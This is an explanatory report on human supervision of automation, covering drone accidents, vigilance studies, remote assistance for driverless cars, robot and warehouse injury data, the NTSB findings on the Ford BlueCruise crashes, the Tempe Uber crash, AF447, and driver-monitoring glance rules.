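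More automation moved some errors from the flight to mission planning. The Air Force's Global Hawk flew entire missions, including take-off and landing, from a plan that took three to five weeks to write and validate. A software bug put a taxi speed of 155 knots into one of these plans. When the crew, unaware of the error, told the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated and ran off the runway. An Air Force analysis that Williams summarises suggested that operators did not watch the planning software closely and so coped less well with faults. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the Global Hawk had only three accident reports.

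### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Landing was the main source of crew error on the Hunter and Pioneer drones. A pilot stood in sight of the aircraft and steered it with a controller like those used for model aeroplanes. Moving the stick left turns the aircraft to the pilot's left when it is flying away, but to the pilot's right when it is flying towards the pilot. The pilot therefore has to reverse every steering movement when the aircraft comes in to land.

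The Shadow avoided this problem with a launcher and an automatic landing system, but this automation shifted landing accidents from human error to equipment failure. Human factors were involved in only 21% of the Shadow's accidents, compared with 47% of the Hunter's, but failures of the landing system contributed to another 25%. Together, the two categories account for at most 46% of the Shadow's accidents, almost the same as the Hunter's share for human factors alone.

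Even the shares of landing accidents can't show which method was safer, because the records don't include how often each aircraft landed. Hunter pilots made seven landing errors, and the Shadow's automatic landing system failed six times. Per landing, the automatic system would have been more than twice as safe if Shadows landed twice as often as Hunters, but about 1.7 times as dangerous if they landed half as often. The aircraft also differed in size and cost. The records end in 2004, so they show what can go wrong with each method but not how today's drones compare.

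### What distance takes away

A remote pilot can't hear the aircraft or feel it move, and sees less of its surroundings. The Predator's forward camera showed a view only 30 degrees wide, about the width of three fists held at arm's length. The Air Force analysis also criticised the Predator's audible warnings as insufficient or missing. Shadow crews had no view at all during landing, so they relied on an observer outside to tell them when the aircraft had touched down and they could stop the engine.

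The link between pilot and aircraft adds delay in both directions. If the picture takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.3 seconds to return, a Predator cruising at 70 knots covers about 22 metres in that time. Cummings (2016), in *Hands Off*, gives half a second as the typical lag between a person seeing a situation develop and responding. With that lag included, the aircraft travels about 40 metres before it begins to respond to what the camera showed.

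Delay also makes steering less stable. A pilot who turns and sees no response may turn further, then have to turn back when both commands take effect. An autopilot on the aircraft avoids this because it can measure and correct the flight path without waiting for the link. The pilot then sends only a height, heading or speed, and Williams describes most of these aircraft as "commanded" in this way rather than flown.

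Supervising automation, rather than controlling a drone by hand, can slow people down when something unexpected happens. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings described a limited experiment with an Army drone. Supervising the automation helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it slowed the response, though operators did no worse than when they controlled the drone by hand. If that result holds more widely, the automation loses its advantage in an emergency.

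### Four hours with little to do

Most drone missions consist largely of waiting. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Participants became less able to stay attentive and were distracted almost half the time.

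The effect on performance is less clear. According to the abstract, reaction times "generally decreased". Taken literally, this means people became faster, perhaps through practice, but it could be loose wording for worse responses. MIT News reports that the best performer concentrated for most of the session, while the next best did almost as well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time. Cummings's team suggested that some distraction may keep people alert through dull periods. A ranking of individuals can't establish this, because capable people may do well despite their distractions.

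Distraction matters more when the operator has to notice a problem that the system has not detected than when the system signals that it needs input. In 2009, the pilots of Northwest flight 188 became absorbed in a conversation and their laptops while on autopilot and flew past Minneapolis. They noticed only when a flight attendant asked about the landing time. Nothing else went wrong in the meantime, so the aircraft landed safely, though late.

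In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Cummings (2013) tested whether alerts could bring people's attention back. Each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the time, but they may not suit people who can concentrate for long periods. A system that alerts everyone equally could therefore interrupt operators who are already paying attention.

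### How many vehicles one person can supervise

One response to boredom is to give each operator more vehicles. Researchers who study the control of several robots estimate the maximum with a simple formula:

number = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely work alone before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with the vehicle. Waiting time is how long the vehicle goes without the attention it needs, for example because the operator has not yet noticed the request or understood the situation.

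Suppose a vehicle can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can attend to 90/15 = 6 others, so one person can supervise seven. If each vehicle also waits 15 seconds while the operator works out what is happening, one person can supervise only 90/30 + 1 = 4. Better displays can therefore help as much as more independent vehicles, since removing the wait brings the number back to seven, and so does doubling the time each vehicle can work alone to 180 seconds.

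The result is an upper limit because seven vehicles at 15 seconds each fill the whole 105-second cycle, leaving the operator no spare time. The formula also uses averages and assumes that vehicles need help one at a time. If all seven need help at once, the last waits 90 seconds for the operator. In a storm or a network fault, vehicles are likely to need help together because the same problem affects them all.

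Emergencies also take longer to handle. If one vehicle needs five minutes of attention, the other six will all reach the end of their 90 seconds before the operator is free, and the first to do so will have waited nearly five minutes. The wait does little harm if the vehicles can stop or circle safely, but it may cause an accident if one is low on fuel or blocking a motorway. The safe number of vehicles therefore depends on what they do while they wait, which the formula leaves out.

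### Remote staff of driverless cars

Driverless car companies also use a few people to support many vehicles, but those people usually respond to requests from the cars rather than watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is roughly 43 cars per person. Under the formula, one person could support that many cars if each request occupied them for 30 seconds, including waiting, and each car went about 21 minutes between requests.

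The staffing figures are weak evidence of how independent the cars are. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour a remote worker was on duty. At 30 seconds per request, the staff could handle one request about every three miles. The cars may need help far less often than that, but all seven companies questioned refused to say how often their staff help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

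The companies give remote staff different powers. In letters to Markey, most of them, including the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), said staff could suggest or approve a path but could not drive. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control of a car only when it is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

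Delay matters most for remote driving. The Markey report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous, and says that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The average one-way delays that companies reported were:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
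| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

A car moving at 10 mph would travel about five metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds each way and a half-second human response. If the car has already stopped and needs advice, a quarter of a second makes little difference, because the person takes several seconds to look at the scene and answer. For most requests, the quality of the answer probably matters more than Waymo's longer delay abroad, which the Markey report treats as a serious risk. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local driving licence but not a US one.

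Remote operators who answer requests from vehicles avoid much of the vigilance problem, since they do not have to watch for hours for a rare fault. But they have not seen what led up to each request. Distracted drivers need several seconds to regain situation awareness even on a road they are already travelling along, while Waymo says that a typical remote interaction lasts only seconds. Fatigue could make it harder for remote operators to understand a scene quickly. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

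The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice. But according to the Markey report, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This is the reverse of the evacuation experiments, in which people followed a faulty robot. The software can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but checking an answer about what a scene means is harder, since the car may have requested help because its software could not interpret it.

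One incident can't show how often such errors happen. Motional reported no crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed, but nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate without knowing the number of requests. The cars are designed to stop safely on their own if the connection fails, but this doesn't protect passengers when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for legislation on delay, qualifications, location and reporting.

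### Injuries in places with more industrial robots

Industrial robots usually take over the physical work. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared injury rates at US workplaces between 2005 and 2011 with the number of robots in the surrounding labour market. An additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8). In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 per 100.

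They used a standard US measure that adjusts for hours worked:

injury rate = injuries / total hours worked × 200,000.

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working full time for a year. A factory with 40 injuries in a million hours has a rate of 8. If its workforce and injuries both halve, the rate stays the same, so the reduction in the rate is not simply a result of robots replacing workers.

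The injury rate can still fall without anyone's job becoming safer. Suppose half the workers at a plant are welders, with 10 injuries per 100 workers, and half are inspectors, with 2 per 100. The overall rate is 6. If robots replace all the welders, the rate drops to 2, although the inspectors' work is as dangerous as before. Whether the welders are better off depends on what they do next.

Across areas of the United States, the same increase in robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 14.9%, but had no significant effect on suicide. Gihleb and colleagues think pressure on jobs and fear of losing them caused these increases. Their German data, which follow the same people over time, show 5% less disability and no significant effect on mental health. Robots disrupted employment less in Germany, which supports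 their explanation but doesn't prove it.

The US study measured robots by local area, so it can't show whether a particular injured worker worked beside one. Its data also overrepresent large workplaces in dangerous industries. The study is good evidence that places with more robots had fewer injuries overall, but it can't separate the hazards robots remove from the ones they add.

### Fewer severe injuries in warehouses, but more strains

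Warehouse robots often make people's jobs lighter but faster. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. Injuries counted as severe if they made the worker miss days of work, as a broken bone from a fall might. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive strain that led to lighter duties but no missed days.

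Whether total injuries rise depends on how common each kind was before. Suppose a traditional warehouse has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers. After the changes it would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. The total rises whenever the traditional warehouse has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. A company that reports only lost workdays would show an improvement whether or not total injuries rose.

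The pace of work is the most likely cause of the increase. Robots bring the shelves to the workers, who no longer walk long distances and so pick items almost without pause. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but said some had to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. Sprains and strains also rose more in robotic warehouses during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day and the winter holidays, while injuries such as cuts and fractures did not rise as much.

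Some of the shift could also come from the work that warehouses give injured people. If robotic sites have more light work, a worker with a sprained wrist may stay on the job there but go home from a traditional site. The same injury would then count as non-severe at the robotic site and severe at the traditional one. The availability of light work would not easily explain why the difference grows in busy periods, so faster work probably also has some effect.

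Amazon and its critics disagree about whether robots have made its warehouses safer. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* cites company figures for 2022 that show 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* argues that the way Amazon introduced robots has harmed workers. It suggests that part of the reason may be that the company didn't design the technology and the work together, with workers involved from the start.

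Amazon's figures don't show that robots caused the difference, since robotic warehouses may also be newer or handle smaller goods. The figures also cover a later year than the records Burtch and colleagues studied, so they don't directly contradict the rise in non-severe injuries.

### Collisions and maintenance

These strains can occur without contact with a robot, but a collision can kill someone even at a workplace with an excellent injury rate. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water bottling company in Washington State despite safety sensors. The forklift's designers had intended it to sound an alarm and stay stopped until someone removed an obstruction.

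A fence or a minimum separation distance normally keeps workers away from a robot, but people who repair robots or clear jams may have to go inside the fence, and testing a repair may require power. The robot can then move when a sensor clears or a colleague restarts it. Cutting the power and locking the switch prevents this movement. It does not help pickers whose wrists hurt after thousands of repetitions, who need a slower pace or more varied tasks.

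Overall injury rates combine injuries from different causes, such as lifting and robot maintenance. In a factory with eight injuries per 100 workers, one maintenance death would hardly change the rate. A company could prevent dozens of lifting injuries while making its technicians' work more dangerous. To detect this, it would have to record what each injured person was doing and how many hours technicians spent within reach of a robot that could move.

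### Who carries the remaining risk

Because a drone's crew is out of danger, its buyers may accept a less reliable aircraft. Williams cites a Defense Department review that found cost savings mattered more for drones than for crewed aircraft, which led to less reliable parts and fewer backup systems. People living under the flight path may then face more risk than they would from a crewed aircraft.

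Warehouse managers make a similar choice when robots take over the walking and lifting. They can make the job easier or raise the number of items each person must pick. The robots reduce the risk of severe injury either way, but a higher target can cause strains that the old job would not have caused.

It is harder to remove people from repair work. At the National Academies workshop, Cummings warned that robots would break and that businesses were not planning for maintenance. If robots take over more routine jobs, technicians will make up a larger share of the people working near machines, and much of their work will be on machines that are already malfunctioning.

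## What accident investigations found

For its March 2026 report on the two fatal Ford crashes of 2024, the NTSB removed the recording units from both cars, and Ford helped decrypt the data. Both cars were Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph, while a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

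### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was heading home to Houston and following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why it had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the legal limit. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman driving by hand ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes to avoid it. By her estimates, the Ford hit the Honda 5 to 15 seconds later. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver had braked or steered away.

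BlueCruise alerts drivers after they look away from the road for five seconds without a break. This driver received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The camera unit stored his gaze every 0.2 seconds for the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
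| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The San Antonio driver watched the road for one second out of five, but the software classed him as attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the road restarted the alert timer, even if it lasted only 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. At the Ford's speed, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

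Such short glances make it easy to miss a stopped car, especially at night on a nearly empty motorway where drivers don't expect one. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

The NTSB calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the four seconds in the table to the two glances, of five to eight seconds each, that triggered alerts. But most of the first long glance must have come before the 30 seconds began, so the recorded minimum within that period is closer to 10 to 13 seconds. He may have looked away for longer, since the car did not record shorter glances before the last five seconds.

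The driver's account was less clear. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, although a photograph the camera unit took two seconds before impact shows one of his eyes apparently closed and the other partly open. He was looking at the screen at that moment, which may explain why he looks drowsy.

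The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction. It said the distraction was likely from the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also said the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The NTSB could not get records for the driver's second phone. The unit that should have stored what the car's sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

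### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E crashed in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A third driver swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then struck the Elantra at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

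The Ford's driver was 23. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, but could not show whether it was still affecting her. She told the police she had been going no faster than 64 mph.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car alerted the driver for looking away. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her eyes as being on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But its photograph shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

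Investigators tested whether that object could have misled the system. They put a volunteer in another Mach-E, matched the positions of the seat, wheel and arms, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view.

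The test shows that a driver could use a phone this way without an alert, but it doesn't establish whether this driver did. Her phone records show one five-second call nine minutes before the crash, but they would not show the use of most apps. Nobody managed to examine the phone. The NTSB considered phone use likely, partly because she did not react to the cars ahead. That inference is weaker than it seems, since some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an object they were looking at, apparently because they expected the car to act. The Philadelphia driver may likewise have been watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, or she may have been too drunk to respond.

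Her speed reduced the time she had to react. The curve and crest of the road allowed a view of at least 524 feet (160 metres). A car braking at 7 m/s² from 71 mph takes 72 metres to stop, which leaves the driver about 2.8 seconds to notice the Elantra and react. From 45 mph, it takes 29 metres, which leaves about 6.5 seconds.

The real margin may have been smaller, because the car that swerved could have hidden the Elantra. The Ford's sensor record begins only two seconds before impact, too late to show when that car left the lane. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that an attentive driver at the posted limit would likely have had time to react. In its formal finding, it went further and concluded that this driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond. That is less certain, because the driver was going 72 mph behind a car that may have blocked the view.

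The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed limiting feature with BlueCruise. That feature can read speed limit signs, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, the car could have travelled at 65 mph.

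### Why neither car braked

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the system brakes only at 5. The NTSB thinks the radar had detected the Elantra but the camera had not recognised it as a threat. Ford requires more than a radar signal before the car brakes hard, because of the risk of false alarms. Even braking at 7 m/s² for the full 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by only about 6 mph. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the record does not show whether the driver received it.

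The NTSB concluded that these braking systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness. When Ford built the cars, US tests of emergency braking with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, and the European test to about 50 mph. Ford representatives said they would not expect current systems to brake in these conditions. If the Philadelphia car had been travelling at 45 mph, it would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or to soften the impact.

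BlueCruise allowed people to drive hands-free at speeds where neither its cruise control nor its emergency braking could be expected to stop for a stationary car. The driver was the only safeguard against that hazard. The owner's manual did not make this clear. It said in one place that emergency braking worked up to the car's top speed, and in another that darkness could impair it.

*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, by Skores, reports Ford's response that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the equipment mostly worked as designed and the NTSB criticized the design. Besides the alert timer and the speed settings, the NTSB objected to letting drivers use BlueCruise hands-free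 in work zones with reduced speed limits and switch off emergency braking while using it. Neither driver had switched off emergency braking, so that objection concerns a possible future crash.

### The test vehicle in Tempe

An earlier crash shows how a company can depend on a human supervisor while making that person's job harder. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona.

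The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The car, travelling at about 44 mph, could have stopped in time if it had begun braking at 7 m/s² within about four seconds of first detecting her.

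With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. That left the safety driver to intervene, and she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

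The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. The cabins had cameras, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company.

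Unlike the Ford drivers, who were customers, the Tempe driver was an employee whose only task was to supervise. Her employer could have monitored her for inattention more easily than a carmaker can monitor its customers. A second person or regular checks of the video might have prevented the death, even with the same software.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

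The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until then if the crew had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were.

The BEA found that the two co-pilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They seem more likely to have never learned this skill than to have lost it. The autopilot usually does the flying at cruising altitude, so they would have had little chance to learn on the job.

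The pilots also got confusing information from their instruments. The stall warning sounded for most of a minute, but neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The flight director display sometimes reappeared and indicated that the pilot should climb. No instrument directly showed the angle between the wing and the airflow, which determines whether a wing stalls.

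Each of these problems made the others worse, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The crew might have done better with a clearer display, or with enough training to ignore the misleading one. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Nearly all of Casner's pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning in the simulator. The accident therefore shows how badly a sudden takeover can go, but not how most pilots would respond.

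### Tesla crashes under investigation in 2026

In some recent Tesla crashes, investigators have had more trouble establishing whether the automation was on. Tesla has offered Autopilot and a more capable system called Full Self-Driving, and has required drivers to supervise both.

In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported that NTSB investigators had confirmed that a Tesla driver overrode the Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash in Texas. This means the driver's input took precedence over the system's. The override does not by itself explain the crash, because a driver may override a system by mistake, to correct an error, or in a late attempt to avoid a collision. NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

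After a crash in Fairfield, the first reports that the system had been on were based on the driver's word. Drivers have a reason to blame the car, and the IIHS survey of owners suggests they can also be mistaken about what the system was doing. Both Ford drivers told police that their automation was on, and the recordings confirmed it, but one underestimated her speed by at least 8 mph.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes in which reports to NHTSA listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. Parts of the federal records are redacted, which limits what the public can learn from them. The word "engaged" also needs care because, under the 30-second reporting rule, it could apply to the Texas crash, in which the driver had overridden the system.

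NHTSA's engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas is a stage of a defect investigation in which the agency examines whether many cars share a safety problem. It may then seek a recall. The 3.2 million figure is the number of cars that might be affected, not the number that have crashed or are known to be faulty.

### Hindsight and the label "overreliance"

Investigations are good at tracing how an accident happened. Crash statistics could not have shown that a 0.2-second glance restarts Ford's alert timer. One case is enough to prove such a flaw exists, and anyone with the same car can repeat the phone test.

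A few cases can't show how much a flaw or a behaviour raises the risk of a crash. Both Ford drivers appear to have been disengaged, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often other BlueCruise drivers are that disengaged. Suppose disengagement had no effect on crashes. If drivers were disengaged 5% of the time, both drivers in a pair of crashes would be disengaged by chance in one pair out of 400. If they were disengaged half the time, it would happen in one pair out of four. The NTSB also chose these crashes because people had died, so they do not represent all crashes with BlueCruise.

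Knowing the outcome can also distort how investigators judge the driver. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about unfamiliar historical events, and those who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as more foreseeable from the facts. Once we know that a stopped car was ahead, a look at a navigation screen seems reckless, though on most evenings the same look would have had no consequences and nobody would have called it overreliance.

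One safeguard against hindsight is to apply a standard that does not depend on the outcome. The NTSB notes that each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen was shorter than NHTSA's recommended maximum of two seconds. But Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, also treats a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within 30. The San Antonio driver was probably near or over that limit, so his inattention would have been a concern even if the lane had been clear. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, which would have been wrong even without a crash.

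It is harder to show that the automation caused the drivers' inattention. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. By that definition, nearly any distracted driver with BlueCruise on is overrelying on it. The claim that overreliance caused the distraction is stronger, because it implies that the driver would have paid more attention without the automation. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. The Ford's camera unit stores gaze data only while BlueCruise is on, so it could not show how often this driver looked at the screen when the system was off.

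Alcohol raises the same problem in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB reports that crashes involving drunk drivers account for about 30% of US traffic deaths, and most of those drivers presumably had no partial automation. This driver might also have crashed without BlueCruise, perhaps sooner. BlueCruise may have kept her in her lane until she reached the stopped cars, or it may have made her willing to pick up a phone. The NTSB's press release (2026) put overreliance in its headline and did not mention alcohol, so it gives a simpler picture than the full report.

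In every earlier investigation of a crash with partial automation, the NTSB had also listed inattention or distraction due to overreliance among the probable causes. The evidence was strong in some cases. The driver in a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone. In a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In other cases, investigators inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard. This inference is the most prone to hindsight bias, since the hazard may look more obvious afterwards than it did to the driver.

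It would be best to compare drivers who crashed with drivers who met similar hazards and avoided them. The woman who avoided the Honda in San Antonio is one example, but she was driving by hand and investigators had no recording of her gaze. Ford's cars could provide other examples, because their camera units are designed to save gaze data when a driver using BlueCruise brakes suddenly, as well as when the airbag unit detects a crash. If Ford collected these recordings from many cars, researchers could compare where drivers were looking before they crashed or avoided a crash.

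## Designs that keep the operator attentive and in practice

In both Ford crashes, camera-based monitoring software rated the driver attentive, so better monitoring is an obvious remedy. Researchers have also proposed leaving part of the steering to the driver, training people before they use the automation, and handing the task back to them from time to time. Most tests of these ideas have measured glances, reaction times or quiz scores, so researchers can still only infer their effect on crashes.

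### How a car times a driver's glances

A driver monitoring system usually has a camera that faces the driver and tracks the head and eyes. The software divides the driver's surroundings into gaze zones, such as the windscreen, mirrors, instrument panel and centre screen, and works out which zone the driver is looking at. Designers have to decide which zones a driver can look at and still count as watching the road. Checking a mirror, for example, takes the driver's eyes off the road ahead but is part of driving safely.

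The simplest rule is a single-glance timer, which starts when the driver looks away and resets when the driver looks back. Ford's timer runs for five seconds. According to the NTSB, a driver who is looking at the instrument panel when the time runs out gets only a visual alert at first, then an alert in two forms three seconds later. A driver looking anywhere else off the road gets the two-form alert immediately.

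An accumulated-glance rule adds up the time a driver spends looking away within a recent period. Euro NCAP's limit is ten seconds in any 30. A driver who repeatedly reads a phone for three seconds and then looks at the road for one would reach that limit after 13 seconds.

| Time | Driver looks at | Single-glance timer | Total away in the last 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 s | Phone | Reaches 3 s | 3 s |
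| 3 to 4 s | Road | Resets | 3 s |
| 4 to 7 s | Phone | Reaches 3 s | 6 s |
| 7 to 8 s | Road | Resets | 6 s |
| 8 to 11 s | Phone | Reaches 3 s | 9 s |
| 11 to 12 s | Road | Resets | 9 s |
| 12 to 13 s | Phone | Reaches 1 s | 10 s: alert |

A five-second timer would never trigger an alert, however long the driver kept this up. The accumulated rule triggers one after 13 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled about 400 metres. But the accumulated rule would allow a single nine-second look at the phone, so a car needs both rules. Even with both, a driver who knew the limits could look away for almost a third of the time.

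A stricter rule also produces more unwanted alerts. A driver who checks the mirrors, speed and navigation for one second in every two and a half looks away from the road for 12 seconds in 30, even though each look is short. Designers can exempt the mirrors, but then the camera has to distinguish a look at the door mirror from a look at a phone held near it. Drivers who find the alerts annoying may stop using the automation or look for ways to avoid the alerts without watching the road.

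### Requirements for monitoring

Euro NCAP's limit affects a car's safety rating, not whether a company may sell the car. In 2024, IIHS also began rating the safeguards in partial automation. It looks for systems that monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate their alerts quickly, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. Of the first 14 systems, 11 received the lowest rating and none received the highest. UN Regulation 171, which took effect the same year, requires Level 2 cars to detect a disengaged driver and escalate their warnings. It is binding in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

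In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation. The monitoring systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over a long period, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. They would also have to repeat their alerts, in more than one form, often enough to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

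The request contains no figures, so NHTSA would have to choose the number of seconds. It replaces earlier recommendations that NHTSA develop performance standards with SAE International and then require them. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* says a US standard is urgently needed, but the NTSB can only make recommendations. The NTSB also repeated its request for systems that detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit driving. The Philadelphia driver needed that safeguard as well, since a drunk driver can look straight ahead and still respond too late.

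### What alerts achieve

Drivers often obey an alert at once. Ford's data for part of the San Antonio trip show that the driver twice got a message to put his hands on the wheel and did so within two seconds each time. He also got two alerts to watch the road. He must have looked up after the first, because otherwise the system would have escalated instead of starting over, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

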